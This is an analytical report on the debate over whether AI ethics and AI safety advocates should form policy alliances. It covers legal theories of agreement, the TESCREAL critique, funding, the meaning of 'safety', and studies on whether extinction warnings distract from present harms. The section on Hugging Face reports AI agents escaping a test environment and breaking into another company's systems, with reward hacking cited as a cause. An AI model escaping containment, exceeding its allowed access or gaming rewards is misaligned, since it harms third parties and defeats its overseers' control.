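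Joining forces can also reduce each group's credibility. A legislator who considers extinction a fantasy may begin to doubt evidence of discrimination presented alongside it, and one who sees that evidence as partisan may become suspicious of the safety tests. Partners may also start to avoid statements that embarrass one another, and outsiders would then learn less from either. Two groups that reach the same recommendation independently can be more convincing than two that speak jointly. Credibility is therefore a better argument for public endorsements of particular measures than for shared messages.

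### Proposals that ask for less than a coalition

Long before Futerman's post, several academics had proposed ways to reduce the hostility without forming a political bloc. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted researchers on each side to take the other's work seriously. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted them to explain more precisely what they disagreed about, using four questions in place of the labels "near-term" and "long-term":

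- Capabilities: does the work concern current systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem?
- Extremity: how large could the damage be?

A study of whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent concerns current capabilities and distant impacts, so neither old label fits it. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that a central cause of the divide is the tension between how certain a danger is and how extreme it is, since the largest dangers are often the most speculative. They also show how camps can lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom had never assumed that it would come soon. Clearer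 language would have exposed the real disagreement, which was whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, but it wouldn't have settled that disagreement. An advocate could also follow all of Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice and still oppose every bill the other camp supports.

Baum went further and proposed a new division between "intellectualists", who want to develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want to develop it for the good of society. Ethics and safety advocates would both be societalists, and they could focus on activities that required no compromise from either. He suggested making concern for society a professional norm among AI researchers, doing technical work useful for any AI system, and building institutions and government expertise that would outlast a particular generation of technology. He advised starting with present problems because they attract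 more interest. Researchers who learn to care about discrimination today might later care about more powerful systems.

Baum also found it ironic that the principle behind opposition to racial bias, that all lives have equal value, can lead people to give racial bias a low priority. Some people extend the principle to future generations, which could contain far more people than are alive today. They conclude that racial bias matters less because it may have little effect on the distant future. Baum's proposal lets both groups postpone this disagreement over priorities, but his dividing line is less useful now that company leaders also describe their work as a benefit to society and warn about extinction. A coalition of everyone who says this would include many of the people both camps want to restrain.

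### Agreeing on a policy while disagreeing about why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a more exact model for limited cooperation. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on an outcome, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Two judges with incompatible theories of free speech can still agree that the police were wrong to break up a certain march. Sunstein considered such agreements a source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect. In his lectures on *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggested that they also play a large part in democratic discussion outside the courts.

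Stix and Maas adapted the idea to AI, recommending an incompletely theorized agreement when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, an ethics advocate might support a rule letting inspectors examine a company's model before release because people have a right to fair treatment, while a safety advocate might support it because a deceptive model could one day escape control. They could agree on who the inspectors are, what they may see and how long they have without agreeing on why the rule matters.

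Stix and Maas expected such agreements in four areas. Both camps might support more caution in publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, and measures against AI-generated disinformation. They might also oppose systems that let companies or governments steer people's behaviour without their knowledge. On this last point, ethics advocates worry about surveillance and commercial manipulation, while some safety advocates fear that a future regime could use the same techniques to make its values permanent.

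The evidence for joining forces is strongest in military AI, where activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years. Publication looks like a less promising area for cooperation than it did in 2021, because the camps disagree about openly released models.

### When such agreements break down

An agreement of this kind can fail without warning because its members have never worked out its limits. This is the first weakness Stix and Maas acknowledge, and they expect it to matter more if AI changes quickly. Suppose both camps back inspections of chatbots, and the inspectors then ask for power to stop a training run because of what the finished model might do. Safety advocates could see this as a natural extension of the rule, while ethics advocates could see it as a power based on speculation, which they never agreed to.

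A quick agreement can also prevent a better one. Two groups that settle on inspections may stop talking, when a longer argument would have led both to prefer a licence for every developer. Stix and Maas therefore treat these agreements as stopgaps. They also admit that others might contest their proposal's assumptions that AI policy is urgent and that the disagreement is intractable.

They consider an agreement on vague principles the worst outcome. If the camps jointly declare that companies should develop AI responsibly, they give up the chance to examine their differences and get no enforceable rule in exchange. A certification scheme with named tests would at least commit them to something. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) explains why vague wording can still be tempting. It distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech",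 from agreements on particular practices. People who write a constitution need the abstract kind because they leave much to later courts, but campaigners for an audit law can't count on a friendly court to supply the tests they left out.

Legal practice is also a less secure model for campaigning because a judge has to decide the case, while an advocacy group can leave the alliance whenever it gets a better offer. Loi and colleagues argue that cooperation between the camps breaks down when safety advocates treat existential risk as categorically more important than present harms. On that reasoning, even a small probability of extinction, multiplied by a nearly endless number of future generations, outweighs any violation of anyone's rights today. Loi and colleagues consider genuine dialogue impossible while this way of thinking dominates.

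That isn't true of the whole safety camp, because many of its members fear for people alive now and don't rely on such calculations. Two groups can also support the same bill without ranking dangers the same way, which is the point of Sunstein's idea. But the ranking matters once the industry offers to accept only the frontier audits. An advocate who gives extinction overwhelming weight has a reason to take that offer even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Ethics groups considering an alliance would therefore want their partners to promise, before the bill reaches committee, to refuse such an offer.

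## Why do some AI ethics scholars refuse an alliance?

Some AI ethics scholars would refuse an alliance even if safety groups promised never to trade away the hiring audits. They think campaigning beside people who warn of extinction spreads a false account of the technology and helps the companies that sell it. They also distrust the safety movement's ideas and donors. A more conciliatory group objects mainly to how narrowly safety researchers define "safety", and some of its members have worked with safety advocates to widen the definition.

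### Whether extinction warnings have earned support

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, denies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. She traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. If she is right, a chatbot, a face-recognition camera and a program that ranks job applicants are separate products that happen to share a label. A warning about what "AI" will do to humanity then has no definite subject, and an ethics group that agrees with her would consider the warning empty even as it endorsed it.

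DAIR made a related complaint in 2023 about the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". Gebru and her co-authors argued that such language makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text. Readers may then trust the output too readily, or blame the machine for harm that its builders caused. They also rejected the letter's assumption that society must adapt to a technological future already on its way. They described the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation could change.

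An ethics group that signs a joint press release for an audit bill could weaken its own argument in a later lawsuit. For example, the release might warn that frontier models could escape human control, and newspapers might lead with that warning. A month later, the group might help a man sue over a chatbot's false medical advice, arguing that the chatbot understands nothing and that its maker is responsible for every word. The company's lawyers could then quote the press release, in which the group seemed to treat the product as having a will of its own.

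Critics also question the forecasts behind the warnings. Loi and colleagues point out that probabilities of advanced AI are personal judgments, collected by polling experts about something that has never happened. Unlike the odds of a coin toss, they can't be checked by repeated trials. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. But the survey dates from March 2025, and a researcher who doubts current approaches may expect a different one to work. A system could also cause a catastrophe without matching people at everything.

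Safety advocates reply that their critics often use insults instead of arguments. Bristow and colleagues record complaints about terms such as "spicy autocorrect". These terms don't settle whether language models could be the basis for autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. Such agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, so a critic can no longer treat the question as hypothetical. But the break-in doesn't show that extinction is likely, and an ethics group may still refuse to endorse that claim.

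The group can do so and still support the bill, testifying for audits in its own words and from its own evidence without signing a joint statement. If "AI" is too vague a term, as Bender argues, legislators should specify exactly which systems the bill covers, for example by the decisions those systems make or the computing power used to train them. Her objection is therefore much stronger against a single coalition with shared messages than against an issue alliance.

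### Who benefits when AI sounds all-powerful

Critics of the industry framing think that frightening descriptions of AI help to sell it. *The AGI Mythology* is a chapter of *Artificial Power*, a report by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They begin with the companies' claim to investors that AGI is months or weeks away and will transform society. They argue that this promise brings in money for data centres and makes the technology seem inevitable, since if one firm doesn't build AGI, another will. Governments then have an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use.

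Some AI ethics scholars complain that nobody agrees on what AGI is. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of "geniuses in a data center", while an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A goal this vague can justify almost any harm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for example, dismissed concern about data centres' emissions, arguing that AGI offers the best chance of solving climate change.

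Warnings of catastrophe have a similar effect, according to the AI Now Institute. They make flawed products look all-powerful and support the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. They also reduce the policy debate to whether development should go faster or slower, which leaves out nurses who want a say in how their hospitals use AI and parents who oppose face recognition in their children's schools. The institute claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much to speed up the industry "as anything or anyone else".

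It documents the sales pitch much better than the effect of the warnings. For the last claim it cites an article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears, which can't show how much those fears increased investment or adoption. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar accusation, calling the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and concentrated computing power. It also says that a financial bubble has inflated the thesis. But investors' enthusiasm isn't evidence of whether the technology is dangerous, because people can overpay for a product whether or not it is harmful.

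Loi and colleagues explain why a company might be comfortable with talk of extinction. If AI remains controllable, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about them. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid blame for the harm its products do now. This reasoning doesn't extend to many of the remedies, because a moratorium on training or strict liability for accidents would cost investors money long before any catastrophe.

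The companies' behaviour supports this reply. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, which would be strange if such bills merely advertised their products. Critics can answer that a firm may enjoy the publicity and still fight rules that would cost it money. They can also point to Anthropic, which has paid for political campaigning in favour of AI safety laws. A laboratory that already spends heavily on safety might gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same.

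Neither fact settles the motives of the whole industry, but ethics groups can judge a proposal without knowing them, by looking at what it would make companies do. A statement that AI might end humanity commits its corporate signatories to nothing, so an ethics group has good reason to suspect it. The group has less reason to suspect a law that lets inspectors into a company's laboratory and fines the company for lying to them, because such a law does little to advertise the company, whatever its supporters believe about superintelligence. A law that only the largest firms can afford to obey is harder to judge, because it could both restrain those firms and protect them from competitors.

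### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the underlying problem is the attempt to build AGI at all. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs and communities: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology, extropians and cosmists hope posthuman minds will spread through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better. Longtermists give great moral weight to the effects of our actions on the distant future.

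DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* sets out these scholars' main claim, that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the AGI movement. They say this produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders use words like "safety" to escape accountability. Torres also finds that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. If so, an ethics group that joins safety advocates against the accelerationists is taking sides in an argument within the industry's own movement.

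The paper also contains an engineering argument, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in its abstract. Engineers can test a system with a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined one such as AGI. A hospital that buys software to transcribe consultations can measure its errors on different accents, drug names and background noises, but nobody can write an equivalent list of tests for a machine meant to do everything. The human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal explains in her summary of the paper, also called *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), that this is why Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-scoped systems.

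The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of the historical argument. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine humanity's future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. The acronym helps to reveal these assumptions, which outsiders may miss. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as though they held them all. An effective altruist, for example, may fear advanced AI and have no interest in living forever or settling other planets.

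Torres is particularly worried that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions who might exist later. Ozy Brennan replies that philosophers of many schools discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that few of the people Torres criticises act on theirs. Large donors in effective altruism also spend money on people alive today. And since most people who fear advanced AI expect it within decades, the real disagreement is about a factual question, such as whether AI could cause extinction in 30 years. People's answers determine whether they give priority to AI or worry more about climate change.

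That is a good answer to the charge that all safety advocates share one dangerous philosophy. It is less reassuring about the people with the most money and influence, since a minority with extreme beliefs can still direct a movement. It also doesn't address the engineering argument, because whether anyone can test a general-purpose system doesn't depend on what the tester thinks of posthuman life.

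The history of an idea is a weak guide to the merits of a particular bill. A rule that protects whistleblowers has the same effect whether its first supporter was a longtermist or a trade unionist. Torres, who co-wrote the best-known case against the safety movement, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, as Ozy Brennan notes. That is very close to what the movement's most radical members want. Gebru and Torres's argument for well-scoped systems also points towards restricting general-purpose models, which many safety advocates would welcome.

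The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on power in AI. One of the issue's organisers said in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Sympathetic reviewers can still be rigorous, but they are less likely to question whether transhumanists and people who donate to malaria charities belong in one bundle.

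### Who pays for AI safety

The objection about money doesn't depend on eugenics. Loi and colleagues report that Coefficient Giving directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also report that its technology policy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy, through a series of forums in 2023 and 2024.

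The Future of Life Institute also has an awkward donor in Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the priorities and narrative of the pause letter benefited the institute's supporters.

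These cases show that safety donors have access to powerful people, but they don't show what the donors gained from it. Loi and colleagues don't link any of Heinrich's decisions to the fellowship, and a donation from Musk doesn't prove that he wrote the letter or would profit from it. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety advocates deny that their side has more resources. Ethics groups take money from wealthy foundations too, and DAIR's reply to the pause letter described academics as largely beholden to Silicon Valley.

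Ethics scholars have reasons to fear being the junior partner in an alliance. Bristow and colleagues collect examples of safety advocates dismissing discrimination as a "pet issue" or gloating over the attention their own cause received. Some ethics researchers have suffered professionally for raising concerns about algorithms, often at companies that now talk about catastrophic risk. Critics also complain that safety advocates are mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds. They suspect that elites worry about extinction because lesser harms from AI would affect everyone else first.

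An alliance could reduce this fear by publishing every member's donors, refusing money from AI companies and giving small groups an equal vote. These measures would not protect an ethics group that can pay for one lobbyist from a partner that can pay for twenty. An equal vote would give the group a say in the alliance's position, but when a legislator proposes a late amendment, most of the lobbyists there to respond would work for its partner.

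### Who decides what counts as safe

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in *Science*. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* explains that they opposed a narrowly technical approach. They wanted "sociotechnical" safety research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

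One example of the difference is a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A technical team might check whether the model follows its instructions and whether someone could trick it. A sociotechnical team would also ask whether a tired nurse can overrule the model, what happens to a patient who speaks little English, and whether the hospital bought the system mainly to cut staff. Problems in any of these areas could make the emergency room more dangerous, even if the model passed every technical test.

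"Safety" already had a broader meaning in US policy. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose development Nelson led. The Blueprint called for limits on the use of data, independent audits and action against discrimination, all under the heading of safe and effective systems. Safety advocates were therefore not the first to bring the word into government AI policy, and ethics advocates could argue for returning to its older meaning.

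Some AI ethics scholars do not want an alliance, and one objection concerns the term "AI safety". In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that works on the social effects of technology, objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that her speech still tied policymaking to "safe AI". Even with a broad definition, the vocabulary of safety can hide injustice. Bristow and colleagues give the example of calling a biased hiring decision "misalignment", which makes it sound like a matter of technical adjustment.

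Others also oppose a broad definition of AI safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, as saying it was "totally absurd" to confuse the survival of civilisation with the number of women in headscarves in generated images. He was caricaturing the ethics camp, but legislators who share his opinion may vote against a broadly defined safety bill they would otherwise support.

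Lazar took his argument directly to safety researchers. In November 2023 he helped organise a meeting at Stanford between them and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much safety work. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* later took up Lazar and Nelson's proposal and found significant overlap in the two sides' desire for beneficial outcomes. That kind of agreement is easy to find, since the companies also say they want beneficial outcomes, but the agenda turns the overlap into specific areas of research.

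Negotiation could resolve this objection more easily than the others. The sponsors of an audit bill could define safety to include discrimination, and let patients' groups or unions help decide what auditors test. The AI Now Institute warns that affected communities often get only a nominal role that is "too little, too late". A union with the power to demand an audit would have more influence than one with only a seat on an advisory panel.

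### What changed after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that more than 1,200 agents were involved and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Safety advocates had long predicted something like this, so it was more likely than most events to persuade the sceptics.

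The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) quotes Gebru calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". OpenAI had thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership", although Hugging Face had caught the intruder and then found out who it was. Gebru wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison. The press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done.

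Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said much the same. He imagined a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. People would not marvel at the chemical, he said, but would demand transparency, accountability and stronger guardrails. DAIR had linked his institute to a "dangerous ideology" in 2023. Three years later, the two organisations blamed the same company and rejected its publicity for almost the same reason.

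They still disagree about future risks. Chaudhry wanted protection against "more severe" spills, which assumes that the product may become more dangerous. Gebru saw talk of "model capabilities" as a way to change the subject. Both could support a law that requires companies to report such incidents and punishes careless testing, but they would probably disagree about a law that restricts a model because of what its successor might do.

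Other sceptics reject the doom narrative but still take the incident seriously. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described it as the rise and fall of AI "civilizations". In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) endorsed a reply by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth. Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that OpenAI needed far better testing and containment, but he objected to describing the agents as if they were people. Olson made a similar point and added that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

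Olson prefers an explanation taken from OpenAI's investigation, which includes extreme persistence on difficult tasks and reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed reward hacking as a problem in 2016. The least dramatic account of the break-in therefore does not depend on the AI being sentient, but it does rely on an idea from safety research.

The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) is more dismissive in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. In October he argued that the agents had not really been "hacking", because OpenAI hadn't restricted them properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server. He blamed the panic on people who accept the industry's stories about powerful agents. He may be right about the panic, but poorly restricted agents can still behave dangerously. Safety tests exist partly to find out what a system will do when its restrictions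 fail.

The most prominent scholars who refuse an alliance have not softened their position. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), Bender urged humanities scholars to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative labour, and to resist calls to use "AI" in teaching and research. Someone who wants people to refuse the technology has little reason to value certification that a chatbot is safe. In November, Gil Duran interviewed Gebru in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). He introduced the interview by asking whether stories of a godlike machine were a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Gebru discussed the cult-like behaviour of technology executives and the environmental impact of data centres, which she thinks aren't really necessary.

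In 2025, AlgorithmWatch took a position between refusal and alliance. Loi and colleagues wrote that they take long-term risks seriously and would borrow forecasting methods, provided that a focus on numbers doesn't lead people to overlook rights and justice. They also suggested that human rights violations could lead to catastrophe in a way safety researchers tend to neglect. The violations could erode democracy, and a country without working democratic institutions may be unable to cooperate against a threat to its existence. This argument gives even advocates who care only about extinction a reason to protect people from abusive AI today, though Loi and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more research.

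*Humanity in the Age of AI* cites the work of Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, to support its claim that existential risk is a distraction. Yet in 2026 Whittaker signed a joint declaration on AI with people who consider that risk the most important problem in the world.

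## Does warning of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Many AI ethics advocates agreed that extinction warnings distract from the damage AI already does. Experts interviewed for an older study, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, had said much the same about stories of superintelligence. If these critics are right, an ethics group that joins safety advocates helps spread a message that harms its own cause.

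Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested in Noema that talk of extinction could distract regulators, researchers and the public from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. They reasoned that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding what to attend to.

Even if attention is limited, the attention that warnings of catastrophe attract may come from subjects other than AI. Suppose a legislative committee spends four days a year on AI, all on present harms. After the warnings, it spends ten days on AI, five of them on present harms. The share for present harms has halved, but the time has risen from four days to five. Whether the warnings took time away from present harms depends on how many days the committee would have spent on them otherwise, which could have been four or all ten.

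Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as a claim about talent, funding and attention, but decline to settle it. The argument is easier to test as three separate claims, about public concern, policymakers' time, and research effort and funding.

### Public concern

Of the three, only the public's concern has been tested in large experiments. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online studies with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024, in the United States and, for half of the second study, the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the results.

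Participants read five headlines and their opening lines about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

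If extinction warnings distract people, the existential-risk headlines should lower the ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how much those ratings changed, with p-values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the large number of hypotheses they tested. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
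|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, and the result narrowly missed significance. The drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and partly meant as a check on the first two. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants did take in the headlines, because their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose on the five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

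Participants could give every danger a ten on these ratings, so the ratings don't show which danger they would put first when choosing between two bills or two charities. The earlier studies also asked about petitions and AI policies, but the article's conclusion about distraction rests on the three ratings alone. Participants also saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see in months of news coverage. And the studies took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an event that may have made warnings of catastrophe more gripping.

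In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the safety camp's forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study is good evidence about what people say they worry about, but that is only part of the distraction claim.

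Daniel Friedrich had reached a similar result in a survey of 82 students, a four-week project for a course on AI governance in October 2023. He varied whether students thought first about AI safety or AI ethics. Those who started with safety were no less concerned about biased AI, and they gave more support to policies against it (a standardised effect of 0.23). Students who were more concerned about one issue also tended to be more concerned about the other (a correlation of 0.28).

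Friedrich's study adds little to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. If he divided the students evenly, each group had about 41 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. He could easily have missed a moderate distraction effect. The correlation doesn't test distraction, because people who distrust technology may worry about both dangers whatever news they read. Friedrich posted the study as a preprint and called the survey tiny.

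No other team appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and newer studies address different questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. But the survey covered only existential risk, so it can't show whether concern about anything else fell.

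Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that nearby harms, such as lost work and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more effectively. Risks to jobs and children stood out, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. The researchers work for campaigning organisations and wanted to know what mobilises people, so they didn't test whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms either. But their results make it harder to believe that extinction warnings have captured the public's attention.

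### Policymakers and the press

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, still calls the distraction claim contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. For example, a government institute that tests whether models can help with biological weapons may never learn how many people lost benefits because of faulty software.

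*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, December 2023) was the first serious attempt to check the policy claim. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety camp, complained that people on both sides made or denied the claim without looking at any evidence.

His best evidence was the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023, after months of extinction warnings. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources and legislative attention. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference.

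The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, and he thought it natural for an international summit to choose global dangers. Even so, an ethics group that wanted ministers to discuss biased welfare software got at most one of the four roundtables.

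Grunewald also analysed Google searches from January 2022 onwards, adjusting for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, but admits this is unlikely. Prominent ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during the warnings than before, which suggests their audience was growing, though followers are a poor measure of influence over a law.

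Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. But the veto doesn't show what legislators, their staff and advocacy groups would have done with the months they had already spent on the bill. Swoboda and colleagues also take much of their evidence on search interest and funding from Grunewald, so their paper isn't independent confirmation of his. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

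They concede that some distraction is possible in practice. For instance, if a government paid to remove bias and toxic material from training data, someone concerned mainly with existential risk might consider that ineffective and want the money spent elsewhere. But warnings may sometimes help pass laws against present harms. Friedrich notes that a group of European Parliament members wrote their own version of the 2023 pause letter, although they were sceptical of its talk of extinction. He thinks this may have sped up the EU's AI Act, but he can't show that it did.

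The UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

The press does not seem to have been preoccupied with extinction either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to list the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks ranked first and legal and rights-related risks second, while existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. The ranking covers the whole period, so it can't show whether the press would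 have covered discrimination more without the warnings.

Silva and Oduro (2026) observe in *Whose Safety?* that most frontier developers' safety frameworks require action when a model becomes dangerously capable with weapons or hacking, but contain no comparable trigger for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. The frameworks thus leave out many present harms, though a company may address discrimination under another policy, and nobody has shown that companies would add a discrimination trigger if they worried less about weapons. Silva and Oduro also assert that AI safety has shifted political attention away from current harms, but they did not measure this.

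No one seems to have directly measured how policymakers spend their time. A researcher could count hearing days, staff assignments and enforcement cases in several legislatures and agencies before and after 2023, and compare places where extinction warnings received more attention with places where they received less. Without such a study, the evidence rules out only the extreme claim that governments stopped dealing with present harms.

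### Research and money

Silva and Oduro measured what researchers work on by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, safety grew from 34 papers a year to 1,282, or from 0.5% of each year's papers to 6.4%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but ethics also nearly quadrupled, from 318 papers to 1,213, and stayed at about 5% to 7% of each year's papers. Ethics papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69 and remained roughly the same share of ethics research.

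The trend is less reassuring at the mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing. Ethics made up 4.2% of papers there in 2025, and the paper's totals imply a share of about 3% in 2020–22 and about 5% in 2023–24. The share therefore rose in the two years when safety research took off, then fell partway back as safety kept growing. That fall is the closest thing in the data to safety displacing ethics, but it has another possible cause, since Silva and Oduro note that research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion has come under attack.

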